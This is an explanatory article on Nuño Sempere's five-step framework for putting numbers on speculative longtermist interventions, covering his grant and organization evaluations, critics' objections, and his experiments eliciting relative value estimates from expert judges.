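# Nuño Sempere's five steps for quantifying speculative interventions

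## The evaluations that came first, to 2021

In February 2022, Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), proposed five steps for estimating the value of speculative interventions. These are projects whose value depends on uncertain and mostly unobservable effects, such as a small reduction in the risk of human extinction. Over the previous year, Sempere had tried to evaluate grants, forum posts and whole organizations of this kind, but had not produced numbers that a donor could rely on to compare them.

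QURI is a nonprofit that studies forecasting and epistemics (roughly, how people come to hold accurate beliefs). It was founded in 2019 and had raised over $850,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum page *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermist donors fund research on AI safety, work on pandemics and nuclear war, and training for people who might later do such work.

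Some of that money goes through the Long-Term Future Fund, where a small group of managers decides which grants to make with donors' money. The Fund's *November 2018* (2018) announced $95,500 in grants after a very short application process that still drew over 50 requests from smaller projects. In the next round, the managers used independent voting and discussion to award $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to the Fund's *April 2019* (2019). The manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote up the reasons, which were often judgements about the applicant. Alex Zhu, for example, backed three independent AI safety researchers because their research directions looked promising and he learned a lot whenever he talked with them.

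Donors to global health had firmer estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In outline, GiveWell starts with what a sum of money buys, such as a number of insecticide-treated bednets, and uses randomized trials to estimate how much each net reduces child deaths. It then adjusts for local conditions to get a cost per death averted. Some charities raise incomes instead of saving lives, so GiveWell also sets moral weights, which specify how much extra income counts as much as averting one death. This lets it compare every programme in the same unit, and it has long expressed the results as multiples of the good done by giving cash to poor households.

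A longtermist can do the first part of this and count papers or workshops. But there is no trial evidence, because nobody can observe the catastrophe that a workshop prevented. There are also no exchange rates between a paper on AI and a meeting with members of parliament. The difficulty is fundamental, because longtermists deliberately look for impact where it is harder to measure. Donors instead had mostly prose evaluations, such as the yearly review of AI safety charities by the forum user Larks.

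### The Fund's grants, two years on

In June 2021, Sempere checked the outcomes of the grants from those two rounds, at the suggestion of Ozzie Gooen of QURI. He wrote in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* that he briefly searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a forum on rationality and AI) for each grantee. He consulted few other people and aimed for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He sorted 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, into five categories.

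| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He did not name the grants, but Gooen had received $90,000 over the two rounds.

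By these counts, 11 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. That is 48% of the total, or 65% of the 17 grants that Sempere had enough information to judge. Both percentages are higher than the "30 to 40% success rate" he wrote of, which he found intuitively disappointing, though perhaps a sign that the Fund was taking the right amount of risk. The successful grants received 41% of the money and made up 39% of all 28 grants, including the five he skipped. Both of these figures are near the top of his range, but he did not explain which figure he had in mind.

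The last row is important because it holds over a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to infer that a grant had failed if he found nothing about it online. He gave up that inference after following up on some of these grants and finding work that was unpublished or hard to find. Any success rate here is also of limited use to a donor. Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something of similar value, so one success in the table may have done a hundred times as much good as another.

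One of the two evaluations he published in full covers the Fund's $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Before the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000, or 963,000 views in all. A single $39,000 grant comes to 4 cents a view. Sempere assumed a grant every year, which doubles the cost to 8 cents, though he printed 7, a minor error. He also noted that Miles had other income, about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon and probably some advertising revenue, so the Fund deserved only part of the credit. He had in mind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result, which he discussed in the first two posts of his series *Estimating value*. He thought even 30 cents a view would be "still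 pretty cheap".

Cost per view is a narrow measure made for one type of project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one view in 100,000 produces an AI safety researcher. At 4 cents a view, the Fund then pays $4,000 per researcher, which would be a bargain. If it takes ten million views, the price is $400,000. That hundredfold difference matters far more than whether a view costs 4 cents or 8. Sempere himself wrote that the defining factor was probably whether the videos led to researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and that this was difficult to measure. He still rated the grant more successful than expected.

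The other published case was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. According to Matyuhin, the money kept Kocherga going until 2020, when it became financially independent and moved online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated it as successful as expected. A donor could not tell whether Miles or Kocherga had been the better use of money, because there was no way to compare the value of a view with that of a registration.

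The other 21 of the 23 evaluations stayed private, so outsiders could not check those classifications. In *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*, Sempere (2021) set out five options, from publishing everything to publishing only the summary. He chose to publish the summary and two cases, one about a fairly public figure and one about a person who had given permission, because this seemed the least risky option. He reasoned that most grantees had taken risky bets with a high expected value, and that a public verdict of failure might hurt them. His verdicts were also speculative, and a wrong one could do disproportionate harm. Some of the Fund's managers at the time saw the full document, and some of them told him it was at least somewhat useful.

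### Twelve organizations

Later the same month, Sempere (2021) published a longer and more ambitious piece, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, which reviewed 12 organizations to find out how useful a "quantified evaluation" would be in this field. For each organization, he listed the questions someone would have to answer before quantifying its impact, then gave tentative answers, some as forecasts. He spent between two weeks and a month on the work, not full-time.

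Sempere at first expected to produce figures like GiveWell's but many orders of magnitude more uncertain. Such figures could still be useful. In his example, organization A yields between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good for a given amount of resources, and organization B yields between 0.01 and 1,000. A donor should still choose A, even though the ranges overlap heavily.

He came closest to a calculation of this sort with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches foods that people could produce at scale if a nuclear war blocked the sun. ALLFED already had a model of its own impact in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet Gooen built whose cells can hold probability distributions. The model's inputs included the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war, the damage such a war would do to the long-term future, and the share of that damage that preparation could avert. Its output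 was a probability of about 95% that money at the current margin did more good in ALLFED's field than in work on AI risk, and about 60% for the hundred-millionth dollar.

Sempere put in his own numbers and got about 50% and 15%. He endorsed the 50% but thought the 15% was too low. The drop from 95% made him distrust ALLFED's figure, but he was somewhat reassured that his pessimistic inputs still gave about 50%, which made the case for having some organization in this area look fairly solid.

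Two days after publication David Denkenberger of ALLFED replied in the comments that Sempere had misread the model. ALLFED assumed that preparation would avert 3 to 50% of the long-term damage from a war. Sempere had taken this as 3 to 50% of the whole value of humanity's future, and had understandably found it far too high. Denkenberger worked through an example. Take a 10% chance of full-scale nuclear war within 30 years, a 10% loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens, and preparation that averts half of that loss:

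0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005

The gain is half a percentage point of humanity's potential. Sempere accepted the correction and raised his estimate of the averted share from 0–5% to 0–15% in the spreadsheet, but he did not update the article. The published 50% is therefore based on the misreading, although he said the correction changed his estimates only slightly.

Sempere and Denkenberger still disagreed about how well preparation works, a crux that emerged only through a model with visible inputs. Sempere expected plans to fail in part, go unread or fade from institutional memory. He argued that someone with $100 million in 1980 who knew a pandemic was coming within a century probably could not have made Covid-19 more than 10% better. Denkenberger answered that governments had already spent billions on preparing for pandemics, whereas ALLFED could find no preparation for feeding populations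 through a catastrophe lasting several years. He added that the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most.

Even with a corrected 50%, a donor would not have known how to divide a budget, because the figure is the probability that one option beats the other and doesn't measure by how much. If food research were a hundred times better in half the cases and slightly worse in the rest, the probability would still be 50%, but food research would clearly be the better choice.

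Sempere used votes to estimate how much research LessWrong catalyzed. He proposed, "as a rough approximation", that 100 votes on posts represented two weeks of a researcher's work. Readers cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, which implied 800 researcher-weeks. He converted these to 200 months, or 17 years. LessWrong had around six full-time staff, so on these figures it catalyzed nearly three years of research for each year of staff time. He concluded that it produced "substantially more than one FTE worth of research per FTE" (a full-time equivalent, one person's full working time).

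The result depends heavily on the figure of two researcher-weeks per 100 votes, for which Sempere gave no evidence. At half a week per 100 votes, the same 40,000 votes come to 200 researcher-weeks, or about four years, less than the six years that the staff put in. The break-even figure is about three quarters of a week. Sempere also asked how many of the posts would have been published elsewhere anyway. If the share is about two thirds, the surplus disappears even at two weeks per 100 votes. He did present the graphs of site activity as a sanity check on his intuitions, and votes don't measure some of what the site does. For example, one commenter, with a full-time job, young children and no obvious credentials, had begun posting on LessWrong in 2019 and by 2021 was working full-time on AI safety.

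Sempere had less to calculate with elsewhere in the review and relied on other people's judgement. He used status as a lagging indicator for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, he leaned towards the view of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had given it $63 million. For the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he deferred a good deal to its own evaluation, in which career changes accounted for only a minority of the value. He warned there against estimating the measurable part of an organization's impact and scaling up by the fraction it represents, which in his experience led to large errors.

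### The missing unit and the error counts

So the review ended without a ranking. Sempere wrote that someone would have to settle the remaining uncertainties for each organization and then convert all the impacts to a common unit to produce one. He mentioned a few possible units, none of which had a worked-out scale. They included the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist utopia, and the value of the last dollar that Open Philanthropy spends on longtermist work.

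He had already tried a common unit three months before. In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, Sempere (2021) valued ten prize-winning posts, and often the projects they described, in "quality adjusted research papers" (QARPs). A particularly valuable paper counted as one QARP, an excellent blog post as a hundredth of that, and a foundational work such as Claude Shannon's on information theory as a thousand or more. Each estimate was a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. He estimated Larks's charity review for 2018 at 0.04 to 0.8 QARPs, and the grants made by the winner of a $100,000 donor lottery at 0.5 to 4.

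Misha Yagudin, a commenter, found that last comparison odd because it valued one person's well-researched giving at five or ten times a review that, by Sempere's guess, had guided between $100,000 and $1 million. Sempere agreed that it was weird. Part of the gap came from how he had split the credit, and part from the output he assumed per person. He assumed 0.01 to 0.05 QARPs a month for new staff at young organizations like ALLFED, while his figures for an established AI safety group implied 0.002 to 0.015. He noticed the mismatch and was unsure whether it was an error or a real difference. He could hardly have known, because he could only check these values against other people's intuitions, whereas forecasters can usually check how often their predictions come true.

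Readers caught some mistakes, and in May 2021 Sempere listed three: he had ignored what an organization learned from a failed hiring round, underrated a post criticizing the climate charity Cool Earth, and probably underestimated the possible harm of the donor lottery report. He called an error rate of about 30% "quite brutal", and said it was only a lower bound. Near the top of his review of the 12 organizations, he warned that he had made significant errors in evaluating at least 3 of the 10 prize posts, and 2 significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones in evaluating the Fund's grants. These counts include only the mistakes that he or his readers noticed, so an estimate of 0.1 QARPs that should have been 10 would be left out unless it seemed wrong to someone.

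In the prize evaluation, Sempere scored every post on one scale regardless of cause, setting aside the "(difficult) problem" of comparing a paper on AI with one on animal welfare. He wrote that perhaps each cause should instead have its own scale, with a conversion factor that depends on the reader's values, and that he would probably take that direction if he continued with the idea.

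## The five steps and the first objections, February 2022

Sempere introduced the method in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, an EA Forum post that grew out of his frustration with evaluating longtermist organizations without a framework. Funders chose by status, networks and expert opinion. Nobody knew how much good the last longtermist dollar did, so there was no benchmark for new grants. Sempere argued that expected value calculations only had to be better than whatever people would otherwise use, and that they were worth the effort if they led to better decisions. Whether they do depends on how funders respond to the numbers, which he did not test in the post.

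### Narrow units and evaluations

Step 1 is to create narrow units, each suited to one type of intervention. Sempere prefers additive units, where twice as much is twice as good or bad. One of his examples is the micro-covid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid-19. A dinner at 200 micro-covids is twice as risky as one at 100, and a household can add up its risks for the week. An evaluator with an additive unit can likewise sum what an organization produced and divide by the cost.

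The Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy, is not additive. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. Halving the score shows that a forecaster has improved, but not that they are twice as useful. Non-additive units are much easier to create than additive ones.

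Units that are easy to add up may not all be equally valuable. For example, in Sempere's 2021 evaluation of Robert Miles, the second hundred thousand YouTube views are worth as much as the first only if they reach equally promising viewers. Sempere accepted imperfections like this. A unit for research could start with its influence on decisions, and later include mentorship, the authors' prestige and the further research it makes possible. Even a crude count will show when one research group produces far more per staff member than another.

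In step 2, evaluators apply these units. Sempere wanted evaluations with explicit ranges that readers could check part by part and others could combine, so that the values of ten projects would add up to the value of the organization behind them. He thought two existing efforts came closest, a list of promising interventions from the Copenhagen Consensus and Gordon Irlam's *Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy*. Both are broad and quantitative, but he found that Irlam's guide lacked depth, the Copenhagen list was mostly limited to mainstream interventions, and both were a bit outdated.

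GiveWell spent about $8.5 million in 2020 to direct hundreds of millions of dollars, a cost Sempere considered justified. He objected that its evaluations did not use explicit probability distributions and were hard to combine with anything else, so nobody could simply extend them to another field. Users of GiveWell's spreadsheet could change the value of a life relative to a doubling of someone's consumption, but they could not make a doubling from $200 a year count for more than one from $2,000.

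### Conversion factors and wider ranges

Step 3 is to convert narrow units into more general ones. Sempere gave two examples of conversion factors that people already use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts a tonne of methane as 30 tonnes of CO2 over a hundred years, and GiveWell counts saving the life of a child under five as 117 doublings of yearly consumption, each for a different person. Suppose one programme saves such a life for $5,000, and another doubles a poor person's consumption for a year for $300. The first programme's cost for the equivalent of one doubling is $5,000 / 117, or about $43, so it is about seven times as cost-effective as the second. If the factor were 50, the first would still be three times as cost-effective.

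Evaluators can get some of these factors from surveys of beneficiaries or from the choices beneficiaries make. For others, Sempere suggested estimating what people would be willing to pay if they had thought more and knew more. As a last resort, evaluators could build a scale by comparing items with one another.

Sempere wanted to separate uncertainty about how much a project achieves, such as deaths prevented or percentage points of existential risk removed, from uncertainty about how good that achievement is. The first belongs in the narrow unit and the second in the conversion factor, so a donor who disagrees about the value of a life can change one number and keep the rest of the work. This helps less with existential risk, where the amount can't be observed. Sempere proposed that forecasters estimate the risk with and without the intervention, but conceded that current forecasting systems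 were too weak to do this reliably.

Ranges get wider with each conversion. Take a 90% interval for the amount that spans a factor of 10, and one for the value of each unit that spans a factor of 100. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a thousandfold range, which is too wide, because both quantities are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. If they are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the widths in powers of ten combine like this:

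√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, and 10^2.24 ≈ 170

The product's range spans a factor of about 170. Removing all uncertainty about the amount would only narrow that to a factor of 100, so in this case an evaluator should work on the conversion factor first.

Sempere's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, published in June 2022, has a real example. He started from his colleague Sam Nolan's estimate that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, spends $120 to $960 per doubling of consumption for a year. He then used a factor of 0.2 to 1.3 to convert doublings into QALYs (years of life in full health). Some of GiveWell's weights implied a factor near 1, while commenters argued for about 0.2 because few people would give up half their life to double their income. The result was $160 to $2,700 per QALY, a 17-fold range from inputs with eightfold and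 6.5-fold ranges.

Wide ranges don't always prevent a choice. Suppose two options each have a 90% interval that spans four powers of ten, and the median of one is ten times that of the other. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so each option has a standard deviation of 4 / 3.29 = 1.22 powers of ten. If the two are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.22 × √2 = 1.72 powers of ten. The medians are one power of ten apart, or 0.58 standard deviations, so the option with the higher median has about a 72% chance of being better.

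Sempere guessed, based on intuition from forecasting, that when someone understands two interventions deeply, a reasonable credence about which is better would fall between 70 and 85% more often than between 40 and 60%. The 72% here is just inside his range. With uncertainty this large, a credence of 70% requires the medians to differ by a factor of about 8, and 85% requires a factor of about 60, so his guess implies that gaps of this size are common. In 2021 he had put the chance that food research for nuclear winter beat work on AI risk at about 50%, though after only a shallow look.

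The calculation also assumes that the two options share no uncertainty. If both estimates are multiplied by the same conversion factor, that factor cancels when one is divided by the other. If almost all of the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty comes from a shared factor, and each amount is otherwise uncertain only by a factor of ten, the chance that the higher option is better rises from 72% to 99%. A donor can therefore rank two projects that reduce extinction risk without knowing how much the future is worth, but needs that value to compare either project with malaria nets.

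### Crucial considerations and scale

Step 4 deals with questions that matter more the less alike the interventions are. Sempere's list includes how valuable animals are compared to humans, how heavily to discount the future, whether faster economic growth is good, and how reducing suffering compares with increasing happiness. In the 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

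Research or long-term forecasting might settle some of these questions. Others depend on values, and Sempere wanted users to set those themselves. Food Impacts, a website that ranks animal products by the suffering they cause, already let users enter their own weights. A more flexible tool would let users replace whole assumptions, such as by entering their own formula for how the value of money falls as people get richer. Two donors who disagree could then see whether their disagreement changes the ranking, but not which of them is right.

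The last step is to scale up, with more researchers, crowds of forecasters or software. Sempere suggested that forecasters predict the result of an expensive evaluation, which an expert would carry out only some of the time. If an expert evaluates one grant in twenty for $10,000, picked at random after the forecasts are in, the average cost is $500 per grant plus the forecasters' pay. The forecasters still have a reason to be careful about every grant, but because they are predicting the expert's verdict, they have just as much reason to reproduce the expert's mistakes. Sempere also saw room for very cheap ratings of many more things, like the 1 to 5 scores for forecast quality on Metaforecast, his search tool for predictions. QURI was already building Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with probability distributions.

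### Considerations that reverse the sign

Gavin Leech, who had commented on a draft, replied that steps 1 to 3 were worth millions of dollars even if evaluators only applied them to causes with good data. He was much less hopeful about step 4, which he thought was as hard as solving a chunk of philosophy. He found the considerations on Sempere's list tame, because they only move an estimate up or down. He worried about "inverters", which turn a good intervention into a harmful one, and about further inverters that turn it back, and he saw no particular reason to think the series would end.

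For example, a grant for safety research at an AI company might make its systems less dangerous. It might also help the company build powerful systems sooner, which could outweigh the benefit. But if a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first, the grant might be good after all. Bostrom, in *Crucial Considerations*, calls a sequence of opposing considerations like this a deliberation ladder. Leech said that guessing the number of rungs would not help, because a donor who stops one rung short is doing harm.

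Expected value can handle part of this. Suppose *n* considerations remain undiscovered, and each has an independent probability *q* of reversing the estimate's sign without changing its size. The expected value is then the current estimate times (1 − 2*q*)^*n*. With five considerations and a 10% chance each, that is 0.8^5, or 33% of the estimate, and the chance that the present sign is correct is 66%. A donor who may have missed a consideration therefore still has a reason to act. With twenty considerations, only about 1% of the estimate is left. But nobody knows *n* or *q*, and if they differ between interventions, they can change the ranking as well.

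*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a decision theory paper, gives a more general treatment. Its agent knows that she may meet something her current beliefs cannot explain. She gives each action a probability of such a surprise, and puts one value on what would follow from it. The value of an action is the average of this value and the ordinary expected value, weighted by the probability of a surprise. If an action looks worth 100 and has a 30% chance of a surprise worth −300, its value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A single value for surprise suits reversals poorly, because an inverter does more harm the better the action had looked, though the paper is not specifically about reversals. The agent also has to supply the value herself, as a best guess.

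Sempere answered that inverters are just as much of a problem for people who don't quantify, and that numbers only make the problem more visible. He is right that quantification doesn't create the problem, but his answer gives a donor no way to deal with it. The worry came up again under a later forum post, *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, where a commenter was not sure that many common longtermist interventions had a positive impact.

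Leech had also told Sempere that people are bad at overriding a poor model, even when their intuition was better to begin with. Sempere replied that he would have to demand grantmakers who could combine flawed models with their own judgement, since otherwise the situation would be pretty hopeless. Leech valued intuition because it takes everything into account, whereas a formal model covers only some things, and he thought it was the only check on errors in the model. He did not claim that it was superior. If Leech is right about how people treat poor models, a funder could make a worse decision with an estimate than without one, in which case the estimate would not meet Sempere's standard of "better than the alternative".

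### Means, and the criminal justice example

Leech also doubted that the estimates would look useful even if the quantification succeeded. He expected honest longtermist estimates to span seven or more orders of magnitude, with part of the range below zero. He thought everyone's distributions would look alike and most readers would just go by the mean.

For a donor who wants to maximize expected value, the mean is the right number, but when the interval is this wide, the mean depends almost entirely on unlikely successes. In a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval spans seven orders of magnitude, the mean is about 160,000 times the median, and the best 0.5% of outcomes supply 99% of it. Few evaluators could justify choosing seven orders of magnitude over six, yet narrowing the interval to six around the same median reduces the mean by a factor of 24.

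Sempere agreed that the ranges would be wide, but argued that better evaluation could at least rule out dead ends from the start. His example was the criminal justice programme of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Three months earlier, Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, had announced that after more than $130 million in grants over six years, the programme would leave Open Philanthropy with about $50 million to start it off. They praised its work but thought that GiveWell's top charities could use large sums more cost-effectively. Sempere was pretty sure that any decent forecasting or evaluation system would have shown this well in advance.

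In June, Sempere backed this up with a model. He assumed that spending $2 billion to $20 billion would have a 1 to 10% chance of cutting the US prison population by 25 to 75%, and of doing so 5 to 50 years sooner than otherwise. He valued each year of prison avoided at 0.2 to 6 QALYs. This gave a cost of $1,300 to $290,000 per QALY, compared with $90 to $800 for malaria nets. (He called the range for nets a 95% interval, but it is a 90% interval in his inputs.) If the estimates are independent, his inputs imply a 99% chance that nets cost less per QALY.

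The same model shows how much a mean can depend on the way it is calculated. Sempere first reported an average of $76,000 per QALY for prison reform. Commenters objected that he had averaged the ratio of cost to QALYs, when he should have divided the average cost by the average number of QALYs. If $100 is equally likely to buy 1 QALY or 100, the average of $100 and $1 per QALY is about $50. But the expected number of QALYs is 50.5, so the expected cost is about $2 each. The corrected figure for prison reform was $8,160, roughly a ninth of the original, with no change to any input. Sempere then recommended looking at the intervals instead of the means.

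His model left out prison savings and the cost of new crimes, though he tried to include both in a rougher version. A commenter who had worked with the programme's team for about four months thought the work had been worthwhile for less intuitive reasons. By 2021 it had set the agenda for a field that barely existed in 2015, and other major funders had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to that field. An estimate of QALYs per dollar would include this only if the evaluator also estimated what the new money and the political support achieved.

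The example is weaker evidence for the five steps than it looks. Sempere chose it after Open Philanthropy had announced its decision, and QALYs already worked for both sides of the comparison, which is not the case for most longtermist projects. Open Philanthropy had also made its own estimates. Chloe Cockburn, who led the programme, said in a 2020 interview that it had estimated criminal justice reform at around 250 on a scale where GiveWell's charities scored about 1,000. Open Philanthropy knew the ranking but was slow to act on it. By Sempere's count, it committed about $100 million of an eventual $200 million after it had estimated that the cause was less effective.

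### Would funders use the numbers?

Sempere had acknowledged in the post that the framework could easily be worth nothing if decision-makers did not use it, and he asked grantmakers whether they would. A grantmaker with experience at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to build up the effective altruism movement, could imagine finding an evaluation "super useful", if only because it identified the most important uncertainties about a grant. The grantmaker could also imagine that the numbers might feel too brittle to use and the other insights obvious, but still thought the attempt was well worth making, and would very likely support funding someone with a good track record to evaluate some of the Fund's past grants in this way.

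Tomáš Gavenčiak, who comments as gavento, asked why people did so little quantification already. Sempere had written that the tool was going unused "mostly for unclear reasons". Gavenčiak could think of reasons that people might overcome, such as a lack of skill or a culture that doesn't value estimates. But some people whose judgement he highly respected also quantified far less than they could, and he assumed they had the skill. He therefore expected some real obstacles, such as a bias towards the parts of a problem that are easy to measure and the difficulty of estimating rare but very large outcomes.

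Cockburn discounted her own employer's estimate for reasons of this kind. In the interview Sempere quoted, she said the figure of 250 left a lot out. She also disputed Open Philanthropy's conversion factor, which valued a year of freedom from jail at $100,000. She thought a jail bed left empty for a year could be worth $250,000. She believed the programme's figure was closer to 1,000 than she had been able to show.

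## Tests with expert judges, March to September 2022

Sempere had suggested comparing items with one another to build a scale for conversion factors that surveys and markets can't supply. He tried this twice in 2022 with researchers whose judgement he trusted, on research documents in March and on AI safety grants in September. In both tests, the judges used his app, the utility function extractor, to compare two items at a time and estimate how many times as valuable one was as the other.

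The app picks the pairs by merge sort, which sorts small groups of items and then merges them by comparing the items at the front of each group. Fifteen items form 105 pairs, but merge sort needs to compare at most 45 of them. It also makes it impossible for a judge to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A chain of 14 comparisons would be enough to place every item on a scale, and the extra answers show whether a judge's ratios are consistent with each other.

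Often they don't. Suppose a judge values A at 10 times B and B at 5 times C, but values A at only 20 times C when the app shows those two together. The route through B makes A worth 50 times C, and the direct route makes it worth 20 times C. The app takes the geometric mean:

√(50 × 20) ≈ 32

For n routes, the geometric mean multiplies the n estimates and takes the nth root. The ordinary average of 50 and 20 is 35. If the judge had stated the same opinions in reverse, with C worth 1/50 or 1/20 of A, the ordinary average would make A worth about 29 times C. The geometric mean makes A worth about 32 times C either way.

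The geometric mean fails when a value can be negative, as when a judge thinks a grant did harm. Estimates of 8 and −2 multiply to −16, which has no real square root. Estimates of −8 and −2 multiply to 16, so the formula gives 4, a positive value for a grant that both judges thought was harmful.

### Fifteen research documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) reported the answers of six researchers: Gooen, Yagudin, Leech, Linch Zhang, Jaime Sevilla and Fin Moorhouse. Each spent one to two hours comparing the value of 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment about setting up a charity to Shannon's paper on information theory. A paper on Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it) had a fixed value of 1.

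The judges ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, with exceptions such as a forum question by Zhang, which Zhang rated as pretty valuable and Yagudin did not. They disagreed far more about how much the documents differed in value. Moorhouse judged the most valuable document to be worth about 130,000 times the least valuable, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about four trillion times, and the average range was 7.6.

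Leech thought a range like this was easy to justify. He compared Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a stub wiki page on an election charity. The stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying those factors gives a difference in value of 11 orders of magnitude, assuming value is proportional to all three. If a document's influence depends mostly on whether a few important people read it, the number of readers could be a very poor measure of its value.

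The judges also contradicted themselves. Yagudin's comparisons along one chain of documents multiplied to a ratio of 400 between the first and the last, but he put that ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech tried to be consistent, and Sempere thought he mostly succeeded, but one of Leech's ratios was 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

Sempere had hoped to turn the combined answers into a unit of research value. Forecasters could then have predicted how this group would value a new project, and funders could have paid for it accordingly. After seeing the results, he wanted to improve how he elicited the estimates first. Averaging reduces noise if each judge knows something and their errors are independent, but he was no longer sure how close the average came to the truth. The disagreement also mattered in practice because he expected the six judges to influence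 several million dollars of grants.

Sempere had not told the judges whether "value" meant the total value of a document or only what would have been lost without it, and some were confused. Zhang's criticism was more basic, since an app cannot extract knowledge that the judge doesn't have. He said he had very little intuition for a document's counterfactual impact unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on specific events, such as whether a report changed one funder's decision. Leech suggested that the judges discuss their largest disagreements and then answer again, since many probably came from facts only one of them knew.

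### Nine AI safety grants

Sempere added a discussion to the second test. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, he asked six judges to value nine grants totaling about $4.1 million. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, along with Daniel Filan and one anonymous judge. The smaller grants included about $159,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the tuition and living costs of two AI researchers.

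This time Sempere defined the quantity the judges were to estimate as the value each grant had added, looking back from 2022, compared with a world without that grant. A grant to a successful project could therefore count for little if the project would have found the money elsewhere. The judges could answer with ranges in the notation of Squiggle, QURI's estimation language, in which "1 to 10" means a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between 1 and 10. Squiggle can multiply or divide such distributions as if they were ordinary numbers.

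Each judge first used the app and then a tree of estimates. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, such as AI governance, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One judge estimated that such a year would reduce existential risk by 0.03 percentage points, which would convert the tree's relative values into absolute ones. A tree has only one route between any two grants, so a judge's answers within it cannot contradict each other. Comparing the tree's results with the app's was therefore a better check of the judge's consistency.

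Five judges completed both methods. In 19 of the 45 cases, a judge's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap.

| Grant | Amount | Judges (of 5) whose intervals did not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 1 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | 1 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 3 |
| Oxford, global politics of AI | $429,770 | 2 |
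| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 2 |
| Scholarships for two AI researchers | about $159,000 | 2 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining | $150,000 | 2 |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 2 |
| Stanford, machine learning security | $100,000 | 4 |

This is too many for well-calibrated 90% intervals. If each interval has a 10% chance of missing the true value, both contain it at least 80% of the time, and two intervals that contain the same value must overlap. We would therefore expect at most about 9 of the 45 pairs not to overlap, less than half the number Sempere found. The judges differed a lot, with one judge's intervals failing to overlap on six grants and another's on only one.

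Sempere also thought the judges' ranges were too narrow. Many spanned only one order of magnitude, whereas Leech had predicted seven or more for honest longtermist estimates. One possible reason is that Sempere had not made clear whether he wanted the range of a grant's actual value or of its expected value. A reader gave the example of a research direction with an 80% chance of being useless. A judge could multiply the value by 0.2 or give a wide distribution with most of its weight near zero, so two judges with the same beliefs could give very different ranges. The reader would have asked for single numbers instead. Sempere defended distributions because they reveal disagreements and show how much further research would be worth, but he accepted that they add complexity.

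After seeing both sets of results, each judge gave a best guess, with values scaled to add up to 100. One judge gave 71 to the Oxford grant, which supported the group now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and 21.2 to the scholarships, which came second. The judge valued the Oxford grant more than three times as highly, but it also cost 2.7 times as much. Per $100,000, the values were 16.5 and 13.3, so a donor deciding where to give the next dollar would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

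### Why the answers converged

About a month after the first estimates, the judges discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among them. Of their six final intervals for the Oxford grant, the narrowest was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. One judge allowed for harm, with an interval of −16 to 54. All six intervals include the values from 48 to 54, but this is weak evidence of agreement because one interval spans four orders of magnitude.

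Sempere called the convergence a weak positive signal of accuracy. People who share what they know should reach closer estimates, and a group that defers to its best-informed member on each grant may improve its estimates. But the judges were his friends or colleagues and could have been following one another. They had all read a briefing in which he mixed facts about the grants with his own opinions. Some judges complained about this, while others found the opinions useful.

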